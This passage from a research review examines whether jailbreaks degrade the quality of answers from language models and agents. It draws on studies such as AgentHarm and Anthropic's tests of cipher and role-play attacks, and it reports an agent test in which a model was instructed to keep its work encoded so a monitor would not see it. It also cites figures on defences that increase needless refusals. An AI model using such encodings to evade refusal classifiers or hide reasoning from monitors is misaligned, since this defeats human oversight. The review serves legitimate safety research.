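Whether the loss is inherent depends on its cause. If the rewriter drops a number, the attacker gets a useless answer even if the target model correctly answers the question it received. A larger target model would not help, because it could not recover the missing number. A more careful rewriter could avoid the loss, so this part of the jailbreak tax would be a fault in the attack rather than an unavoidable result of getting past refusal.

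### One attack on agents

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, tested a jailbreak on agents, language models that use tools such as web search and email for multi-step tasks. They wrote 110 malicious tasks, each with a harmless counterpart, and expanded them to 440 by varying the amount of detail and help. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools. Grading mostly uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent a message to the right address, so it depends less on scoring by another model than StrongREJECT does.

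The researchers adapted one attack, a fixed piece of text that can be added to any request, from an earlier attack on chatbots. The table shows results for five of the 15 models they tested. The scores cover only tasks the model did not refuse.

| Model | Refusals, no attack | Refusals under attack | Score on malicious tasks, no attack | Score on malicious tasks under attack | Score on harmless tasks |
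|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 0.4% | 62.7% | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 2.3% | 77.5% | 69.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 90.1% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 91.0% | 81.9% | 82.0% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues use the harmless tasks as the baseline and conclude that jailbroken agents largely keep their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost exactly the same on harmful and harmless tasks, even though the attack cut its refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7%. GPT-4o mini's score dropped by about 10 percentage points, or 13% of its baseline. Across all 15 models, the average score under attack was less than two points below the average on harmless tasks.

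This average may hide some losses, because the models did not all attempt the same tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored about 10 points higher under attack than on harmless tasks. The attack is unlikely to have made it more capable. It still refused 41.7% of the malicious tasks, and those it accepted may have been easier.

This problem doesn't affect GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Large 2, which refused almost nothing with or without the attack. Their scores on the malicious tasks fell by only 0.8 and 2.5 points, so the attack text itself did little damage. But with almost no refusals to overcome, their results cannot show how much overcoming a refusal lowers quality.

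Some of the loss in other models may come from safety training that was still partly working. The researchers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes started a malicious task and then wrote a respectful message where the task called for an insulting one. This lowers the score even if the model could have written the insult.

AgentHarm is good evidence that one attack can greatly reduce refusals with little loss of quality on simple tasks. It cannot show whether stronger attacks generally reduce quality more, because it measures the loss for only one attack of this kind. AgentHarm also describes its tasks as relatively easy. Choosing the right tools and copying details correctly may not require a model's full ability, so the same attack could reduce quality more on tasks close to the limit of what the model can do.

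## Do more capable models lose less, and where does the loss come from?

Nikolić and colleagues found that most jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of the largest Llama 3.1 model about as much as that of the smallest. If that were true of all models, an attack that spoils answers today would still spoil them as models improved. But in a larger test on newer models, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that the least capable model lost about a third of its accuracy on average, while the most capable lost less than a tenth.

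### Six configurations of Claude

The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five multiple-choice tests. Most of the attacks came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's deployed safeguards, whereas earlier studies relied mainly on attacks from academic papers. The tests cover graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), biology related to weapons (WMDP), virology (VCT) and laboratory work (ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, which is about multi-step DNA cloning).

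The models ranged from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's ordinary baseline was well below Anthropic's published scores, so the researchers also ran it at maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. The table below includes both runs. Each cell for the two tests gives accuracy without an attack, then average accuracy under attack. The last column gives the average relative loss across all five tests, calculated from the published accuracies.

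| Configuration | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 8% |

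Before rounding, the average loss fell from 33.1% to 7.7%. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 lost 25.5 points from a baseline of 64.6%, or 39% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with thinking lost 5.1 points from 92.4%, or less than 6%. The gap is wider after correcting for guessing, with Haiku losing 64% of its advantage over chance and Opus about 8%.

CloningScenarios fits the trend much less well. Opus 4.6 with thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a loss of about 25%. In percentage points, it lost more than Haiku did. Without thinking, it lost only 17%. Thinking raised its baseline by 21 points but its accuracy under attack by only about 10, so the jailbreaks removed about half of the benefit. This test accounts for nearly two thirds of the 7.7% average loss. The average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%.

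The 97.0% may be partly luck. All the baseline scores on CloningScenarios are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the test has only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points. The baseline is also the best score from ten wordings of the prompt. The best wording told the model to decode the text before answering, although the baseline text was not encoded. Restating the question first may have helped the model, but this wording may also have scored highest by chance.

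The cleanest comparison in the study is between the same model with thinking off and on. Turning thinking on cut the average loss from 9.9% to 3.5% on the four tests other than CloningScenarios. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 without thinking made almost no difference. Some of the apparent effect of better models may therefore come from extra reasoning, which an attacker can often switch on. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* that reasoning makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed but makes a successful answer more detailed.

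Attackers care more about how much accuracy remains than about what share is lost. Under attack, Opus 4.6 with thinking still beat Sonnet 4.5's baseline on every test and was never more than five points below Opus 4.5's baseline. So the average jailbreak lowered accuracy by about as much as moving down one or two models in Anthropic's range.

Averages also hide large differences between attacks. An average loss of 8% could mean that all 28 attacks cause an 8% loss, or that 24 cause none and four cause 56%. The results look more like the second case. When the researchers sorted the attacks from least to most damaging for each model, the loss stayed low at first and then rose steeply. The rise started later in more capable models, and for Opus 4.6 with thinking, almost all the attacks caused almost no loss on four of the five tests. Since attackers can choose which attack to use, those that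 cause little loss matter more than the average, provided they also get past the safeguards.

### Failing to decode the question

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks were encoding attacks, and a model that cannot decode a question will rarely answer it correctly. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to see whether the models had decoded the questions. The correlation between decoding success and what they call task precision was 0.793. Opus 4.5 could decode at least four encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not.

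This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, but the correlation probably exaggerates the effect of decoding. Opus 4.5 is also better at science than Haiku 4.5, so it would score higher even on questions that both could decode. A better test would supply the question in plain English, leave the rest of the attack unchanged, and measure how much of the lost accuracy came back.

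Decoding explains why some losses vanished and others remained. Several common encodings no longer caused any loss in the stronger models, while a few elaborate ones stayed difficult for every model. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, had already found that attacks using encodings of adjustable difficulty succeeded most often at an intermediate difficulty, and that stronger models could handle harder encodings.

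A model that understands an encoded question may still have trouble working in the code. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. An attack that also disguises the answer could therefore reduce accuracy even if the model understands the request.

The most effective prompt wording differed between weak and strong models. This fits this account, because extra instructions about decoding are of little use to a model that can't decode. For Opus 4.6 with thinking, the wording that most often gave the highest accuracy (in 34% of cases) told the model to decode everything before answering. For Haiku 4.5, the wording that most often did best simply demanded an answer.

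Decoding cannot explain the losses from the nine other jailbreaks, which include role-play and attacks that insert misleading instructions. Most of these losses dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed small. The researchers leave the reasons to future work. The surrounding text may have interfered more with the weaker model's performance.

Refusals may also account for some of the loss, since this study counts them as wrong answers. If stronger models were better at recognizing that a disguised question was harmless, they would refuse less often, and that alone would make them appear to lose less ability.

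### Adding length to the input

Jailbreaks that added more tokens to a question tended to cause larger relative losses. Across all 28 attacks, the rank correlation between added tokens and relative loss was 0.69 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). It was 0.59 among the encoding attacks and 0.72 among the other nine, so the overall figure doesn't just reflect a difference between the two groups. Perplexity did not predict the loss once the researchers controlled for length.

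Zhu and colleagues did not test whether length itself lowers output quality. In an encoding attack, much of the added length comes from writing the question in a less compact form, so the model has more to decode and more chances to make a mistake.

If a model decoded each character correctly 99.9% of the time, it would decode a 200-character question perfectly in 82% of attempts, but a 2,000-character question in only 14%. Many small errors would be harmless in ordinary prose, where the reader can guess the intended word, but they would be more serious in a DNA sequence or a list of quantities.

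Experiments without jailbreaks disagree about whether length alone reduces accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell as the input grew, even when the researchers padded it with blank space to avoid distracting the model. Accuracy also fell when they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduced the drop under masking but explains it differently. Masking leaves long gaps between the visible parts of the input, and such gaps never occur in training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the kind of padding affected accuracy on the MMLU test much more than the amount. Accuracy was 59.1% without padding and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary, visible filler. Masking the same filler reduced accuracy to 53.9%, and replacing it with blank space reduced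 accuracy to 36.0%.

Two more experiments suggest that length alone is a poor explanation. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models batches of items to process and added irrelevant text to each item. The average item grew from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed broadly the same. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that the harm from irrelevant text depended on the text's content and stopped growing after about 50 tokens.

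None of these experiments used jailbreaks, in which the added text is rarely neutral filler and may contain instructions the model has to follow or a code it has to learn. Still, the results suggest that long jailbreaks are more likely to do damage because of the work they require than because of their length. Researchers could test this by taking a jailbreak that barely lowers accuracy and padding it with ordinary text until it is as long as the most damaging ones. If accuracy barely changed, length alone would not be a reason for attackers to avoid long prompts.

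### Tasks that need more reasoning

On average across the models, jailbreaks removed 21.8% of accuracy on GPQA Diamond but only 12.0% on the WMDP biology questions, which mostly test recall. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the loss was larger on GPQA Diamond because it requires more reasoning. To measure how much each test depends on reasoning, they compared the accuracy of models without a jailbreak when they answered immediately with their best accuracy when they could reason first. The average gain from reasoning was about 1 point on WMDP, 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond.

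For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without thinking, the tests that gained most from reasoning also lost most under attack, with one small exception for each model. The rank correlation was 0.90 for all three. It was 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and 0.30 for Haiku 4.5, which did badly on everything, perhaps because it often failed to read the question.

Five tests are too few to support a strong conclusion. Of the 120 ways to rank five tests, five have a correlation of 0.90 or more with a given ranking. A correlation that high would therefore turn up by chance about 4% of the time, or 8% if an equally strong negative correlation would also have counted as a finding. Getting the same result for three models adds little evidence, because all three were run on the same tests under the same attacks. The published accuracies also imply a correlation of only 0.60 for Opus 4.6 with thinking, which lost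 less on GPQA Diamond than on VCT.

The researchers call the pattern suggestive and note that the tests differ in subject, question length and answer format. They conjecture that handling a complicated jailbreak takes up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up over several steps, but they did not test this.

The ranking might also arise because half of the ten ways of asking show the answer options in plain English. Picking a plausible option without having read the question probably works better for facts than for calculations. If so, the recall tests would seem more resistant to jailbreaks than open questions about the same facts.

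Part of the large loss on CloningScenarios may come from the limit of 16,384 tokens on each response. The test's questions are long, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with between 1,300 and 2,300 on the other tests. A model that had to write out a long decoded question may sometimes have run out of space before it reached an answer. If so, an attacker who could get longer responses would see a smaller loss.

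### Why did size not help the Llama models?

The two studies differ most clearly in their attacks. Nikolić and colleagues used no ciphers, so their larger models could not benefit from being better at decoding. Their most damaging attack may also have garbled the questions, which no target model could repair. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, some combined with an encoding, and most of these attacks left the content of the question intact for any model able to recover it.

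But losses from unencoded attacks also shrank in the newer study, so ciphers can't be the whole explanation. The range of models tested may also matter. On WMDP biology questions, which both studies used, the baseline score was 82.8% for Llama 3.1 405B and 82.2% for Haiku 4.5, so by this measure the weakest model in the newer study was about as good as the strongest Llama model in the older one. Losses from unencoded attacks fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, just above the range the Llama models covered. But one recall test is a crude way to compare models, and Haiku 4.5 may well be better than Llama 3.1 405B at following complicated instructions.

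The studies also differ in how much effort went into getting good answers. Zhu and colleagues estimate that using only one of their ten ways of asking would have lowered measured accuracy by several percentage points on most attacks. Strong models seem to gain more from this effort on encoded questions, since they can follow an instruction to decode first. The newer study might have shown a weaker trend if it had used only one way of asking.

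The tasks differed too. Most of the large losses in the 2025 study were on maths problems, where a mistake is more likely to produce a wrong answer than on biology questions with four options.

No experiment has yet separated these explanations. A useful one would run the 2025 rewriting attacks on current models with the same maths problems and score the intact and garbled questions separately. If accuracy recovered only on the intact questions, the lack of improvement with size would mostly reflect the rewriter rather than the jailbroken models.

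### Agents that have to stay in disguise

The largest losses in the Anthropic study came from a preliminary test of agents. The researchers gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that had not been trained to refuse requests and that could use tools and hand parts of the work to other agents. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Under nine jailbreaks, five of them encoding attacks, the average relative loss was 40%, which implies an average score of about 35%. On single questions, the researchers put the same model's loss at 8% to 15%.

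Output quality fell by 1.7% under one simple cipher, 60.7% under another, and 75.6% under an attack that fills the prompt with examples. Every attack except the first cipher reduced quality by at least 10%.

At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and then did the rest of the work in plain English. A monitor would notice that and block it, so the researchers told the agent to use the cipher throughout. Depending on the encoding, the agent did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, and the rest would have been visible to a monitor.

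Zhu and colleagues call the result preliminary for two reasons. First, they measured an agent that partly complied with an order to stay in disguise, which is neither a normal jailbroken agent nor one that could escape detection. Full compliance might have reduced accuracy more. Second, they tried only one of the many ways to adapt a jailbreak for agents, and a more skilful attacker might lose less accuracy. They attribute the poor result of an optimised attack that had done little damage on single questions to a clash with the task instructions.

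Even so, the test detects a loss that quizzes miss. A chatbot decodes a question once, but a disguised agent has to keep up the disguise over many steps, and any mistake can affect later steps. That may be why Andriushchenko and colleagues found so little loss in their 2024 test, where the agents had short tasks and no disguise to keep up.

### Beyond Claude

The trend comes only from Anthropic's tests of its own Claude models. Anthropic has access to attacks and model versions that outsiders lack, but others cannot easily repeat the agent test because it uses internal tasks. The newer models were also trained differently from the older ones, so greater ability may not be the only reason they lost less. Since most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer defeat Anthropic's classifiers, the averages mainly describe attacks that would fail against the deployed system.

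A result from another developer shows that long tasks don't always lead to large losses. In the 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks that work across many requests. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With response-blocking safeguards turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

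This result is compatible with the 40% average loss in Anthropic's agent test, which reused existing jailbreaks with limited adaptation. OpenAI reported its best attack after an extensive search and judged attacks by how many tasks the model completed, so it had probably selected one that preserved the model's ability. With blocking off, the agent also didn't have to hide its work. OpenAI's result shows what a well-resourced attacker might achieve once past the safeguards.

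Outside testers had similar success with less time. The UK AI Security Institute often developed jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, though it had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would have. According to OpenAI, these jailbreaks "appeared to preserve" the model's capabilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity, but the system card doesn't include the scores.

Adapting an attack from conversations to agents seems to take extra work. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the same institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Neither figure measures the quality of the resulting answers. To learn whether the loss on agent tasks would persist, testers would need to record the agent's score each day as they improved the attack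 and check whether it approached the baseline.

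## Do the robustness–accuracy theorems from vision apply to jailbreaks?

The robustness–accuracy theorems from image classification do not establish that strong jailbreaks must lower output quality. That claim needs support from a theorem or a well-understood mechanism, and these theorems are the best-known candidates. They show that, under their assumptions about the data, a classifier that resists small adversarial changes must lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. This is a limit on what a defender can achieve, and it does not restrict how good a jailbroken answer can be.

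### Many weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that training a classifier on adversarially altered images lowered its accuracy on unaltered ones, at least when it had plenty of training data. To explain this, they constructed an artificial problem in which they could prove the drop in accuracy.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier must work out the label from d + 1 numbers, called features:

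- The first feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is random, with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. More generally, the average is over 99% accurate whenever η is at least 3/√d.

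An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can reverse this result. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves the mean from +0.03 to −0.03. The average then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time, even though each change is tiny compared with the noise in a feature. The attacker can't change the sign of the first feature, because that would take a shift of more than 1.

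A cleverer classifier might seem able to avoid the problem, but the theorem covers every possible classifier. If its accuracy on unaltered inputs (standard accuracy) is at least 1 − δ, then its accuracy under this attack (robust accuracy) has a limit:

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

This is because altered inputs from one class closely resemble ordinary inputs from the other. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example have the same distribution as those of an ordinary −1 example. Only the first feature still helps tell them apart, since it is +1 with probability p in altered +1 examples and 1 − p in ordinary −1 examples. Any given input is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times as likely to occur among the altered +1 examples as among the ordinary −1 examples. To withstand the attack, the classifier must answer +1 on altered inputs, but it will then wrongly answer +1 on ordinary −1 inputs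 that look the same. Since it makes such mistakes at a rate of at most δ, it can be right on altered inputs at a rate of at most δ times p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit is 76% at 96% standard accuracy and 95% at 95%. As standard accuracy approaches 100%, the limit falls to zero. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches the 95% limit, so in this example it gives up less than five points of standard accuracy and attacks don't lower its accuracy any further. More training data would not raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

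### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to change the answer. Robust error is the sum of the two. If a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 images and an attacker could flip 400 of the rest, its robust error is 5% + 40% = 45%.

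This equation holds for every classifier because it only sorts failures by whether they would have happened without an attack, so it doesn't prove that reducing one kind of error increases the other. A classifier's boundary can lie further from the images without putting any of them on the wrong side. The paper gives an example of two classifiers that both have zero natural error on the training data, though one is more robust.

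Zhang and colleagues show an actual tradeoff in a special case where the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates between strips as wide as the attacker's reach. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but an attack can't change its answer, so its robust error is only 50%. The tradeoff arises because every point is within the attacker's reach of the other class. The theorem's relevance to real images depends on whether they are also that close to images of another class.

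### How far apart are real images?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, a measure that many experiments also use to limit how much an attacker can change an image.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
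|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In all four datasets, the classes are more than twice the attack size apart.

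Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of separation removes the tradeoff. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still gets it right. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual attack size. The researchers conclude that the tradeoff comes from current training methods and isn't inherent.

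Building this classifier would require knowing every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but the gap is more serious than they suggest, because data from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would look separated too. With 10,000 weak features and a sample of 50,000 examples, even the closest two examples of opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature. That is over 60 times the attack size of 0.06, yet the tradeoff provably exists in this problem. With thousands of features, any two examples are likely to differ a lot in at least one, so distances within a sample are little evidence of whether the classes overlap.

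A better argument against an inherent tradeoff comes from human vision. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out that the attacks in these experiments are supposed to be too small for people to notice, so people can serve as an example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered this argument by saying that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because models use fragile cues that people ignore. The disagreement is partly about whether the last few points of benchmark accuracy depend on such cues.

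### Too little data

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, researchers still have to explain why training rarely finds it. Yang and colleagues found that robust classifiers did much worse on new images than on their training images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier given adversarial training (training on altered images) scored 99.8% on the training images but 83.5% on test images, compared with 93.8% on test images for an ordinary classifier. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. With dropout, one robust method reached 95.2% on unaltered SVHN test images, against 96.7% for an ordinary network.

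Raghunathan and colleagues show that a shortage of data can create a tradeoff even when a perfect solution exists. In a simplified version of their example, the correct output equals one feature and ignores a second. The training data contain no information about either feature's weight, so a learner that prefers small weights sets both to zero. From one extra, correctly labelled example, it can learn only that the two weights add up to 1, so it sets each to a half. This improves the first weight, which should be 1, but worsens the second, which should be 0. If the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's, the learner's average error on ordinary data rises. With enough data to determine both weights, the problem would disappear.

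In line with this explanation, adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less as the researchers added labelled images. This is compatible with the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training can help when data are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which the accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training first grows and then shrinks as data increase if attacks are weak, but never closes if attacks are strong enough to change the correct label.

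They also tested a partial remedy, in which an ordinary model labels a large set of extra images and a robust model then trains on them. They proved that, in a simplified linear setting, this gives robustness without reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 images raised the robust model's standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary model trained with the same extra images reached 96.4% standard accuracy, so the gap between the two models was 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra images.

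### The gap in 2026

Robust image classifiers are still usually less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary models on four benchmarks. Where a published result existed for an ordinary model of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset.

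Robust models were more accurate than their matched ordinary models in only two cases, both by about 0.4 points. In one case, the ordinary model had a related but different architecture. In the other, on ImageNet, the ordinary model's accuracy was the originally published figure, which newer training methods might improve. These cases are weak evidence that anyone has eliminated the tradeoff.

The best robust models are also far from fully robust. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is 93.6% accurate on ordinary images and 75.3% accurate under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top model on the public leaderboard RobustBench is 75.2% accurate on ordinary images and 42.7% accurate under attack. But none of the models in Bunzel's comparison is newer than 2024, so these figures may understate what current methods can achieve.

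Recent theory does not settle the matter either. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study classifiers whose decision boundary can take any shape in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They prove that the most accurate boundary under attack stays close to the most accurate boundary on ordinary data. The distance between the two is at most proportional to the attack size ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε if it has corners.

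The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. It is compatible with Morris and colleagues' own theorem because the two assume different data. The newer theorem requires probabilities that vary continuously, whereas the first feature in Tsipras and colleagues' problem takes only two values. The newer theorem's version for finite datasets would also need on the order of 10¹⁵ examples or more with only ten features and an attack size of 0.1, and even a small photograph has thousands of features.

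*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In some of the cases it covers, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy even with unlimited data, while in others it causes no loss. A robustness–accuracy tradeoff is therefore inherent to some problems and absent from others, and nobody has shown which is true of natural images.

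### Defenders and attackers face different choices

Even a proof that the robustness–accuracy tradeoff is inherent for images would not show that strong jailbreaks must produce worse answers. The table compares the vision theorems with the claim about jailbreaks and with the performance lost by defending a language model, which resembles the vision case more closely.

| Claim | Held fixed | What varies | What improves | What gets worse |
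|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness–accuracy tradeoff | The data and the attacks allowed | The classifier | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Jailbreak tradeoff | The model and its safeguards | The attack | How often the attack gets past refusal or a classifier | Quality of the jailbroken answers |
| Cost of defending a language model | The underlying model and the attacks | The defence | Share of attacks blocked | Service to ordinary users |

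The vision theorems concern a loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs, while a jailbreaker cares about the quality of answers to attacked ones. Two invented examples show that either tradeoff can exist without the other.

In the first, a safeguard classifier decides whether to block a request using features like those in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with p = 0.95. It is 99% accurate on both harmful and harmless requests. A separate model writes the answers, and small shifts in the weak features don't change how it interprets a request. By the theorem's reasoning, the classifier can catch at most 19% of harmful requests once an attacker shifts those features, so the theorem guarantees an attack that succeeds at least 81% of the time. The answers are as good as they would be without an attack. This system therefore has a robustness–accuracy tradeoff but no jailbreak tax.

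In the second example, harmful and harmless requests are so different that a well-designed classifier could separate them perfectly, even in cipher. The developer has not installed one, so the model relies on its own training to refuse, and it reads ciphers badly. A light cipher gets past refusal 20% of the time and leaves the model 75% accurate, while a heavy cipher gets past 90% of the time and leaves it 30% accurate. If no other attack does better, an attacker has to give up output quality for attack strength. But the developer could add the classifier without inconveniencing any ordinary user, so there is no robustness–accuracy tradeoff.

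To derive a tradeoff between attack strength and output quality from the one between robustness and accuracy, we would need a further premise, that whatever an attacker has to change to get past the defence is also something the model needs to answer well. Let c be the smallest change to the input that achieves a given success rate, and let q be the best answer quality possible after a change of that size. If c rises with the success rate, and q falls as c grows, then quality must fall as attacks get stronger.

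The vision theorems don't support the second step. They study attacks that are supposed to leave a picture recognizable to a person, and the equivalent for a language model is a rewording that a capable reader can still understand. If the part of the system that answers can process the rewording, but the part that refuses doesn't detect that it is harmful, the attack works without lowering output quality.

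The premise seems to hold for some attacks and fail for others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports tests of two attacks that split a request into pieces and disguised the answer, a type that had evaded Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49.0% under the other. But OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol and the automated rewording attacks on EvilMath got past refusals with smaller losses.

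An attack might also lower quality by moving the input off the data manifold, the thin region of possible inputs where natural data lie, or by disturbing the model's internal state. Those would be different mechanisms that need their own evidence.

### What defences cost ordinary users

The closer counterpart of the vision tradeoff is the harm a defence does to ordinary users. A defended model may answer their questions less accurately or refuse them needlessly.

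Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, tested seven defences on seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several small open models. They used three sets of prompts:

- To measure accuracy, they took 570 questions from MMLU, ten on each subject.
- To measure protection, they combined 520 harmful requests with six jailbreaks.
- To measure needless refusals, they used 500 requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. Half of these were harmless and half controversial, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

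The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 with the five defences tested on it. The jailbreak success rates are averages over the six attacks, calculated from the published figures.

| Defence | Jailbreak success | Accuracy | Refusals of harmful-sounding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 65% | 8% |
| Filter for high-perplexity prompts | 49% | 65% | 8% |
| Random changes to the prompt | 39% | 65% | 15% |
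| Reminder to be safe | 16% | 66% | 38% |
| Specially tuned safety text | 29% | 46% | 39% |
| Examples of refusals | 12% | 58% | 36% |

The defences that stopped the most jailbreaks also caused many more refusals. The perplexity filter affected neither jailbreaks nor refusals, probably because the jailbreaks were readable text. But the reminder blocked more attacks than the tuned text, kept accuracy 20 points higher and caused slightly fewer refusals. So, at least on this model, the accuracy lost under the tuned text was not necessary for protection.

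Mai and colleagues compared seven existing defences, which is not enough to establish their claim that the tradeoff is unavoidable. They also counted any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so their accuracy figures reflect more than lost ability. The largest loss was on Llama 2, whose accuracy fell from 31% to 2% with the tuned text and 3% with the refusal examples. Both scores are far below chance, so the model must usually have failed to give a valid answer. With the refusal examples, it often refused the examples instead of responding to the user. One defence that retrained the model raised the accuracy of a version of Mistral 7B from 18% to 50%, because the retrained model followed the answer format better.

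GPT-4 became slightly more accurate with three of the defences. The reminder, for example, raised its score from 77% to 82%, perhaps because the model reasoned at greater length. But the reminder also increased the model's refusals of harmful-sounding requests from 9% to 22%, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

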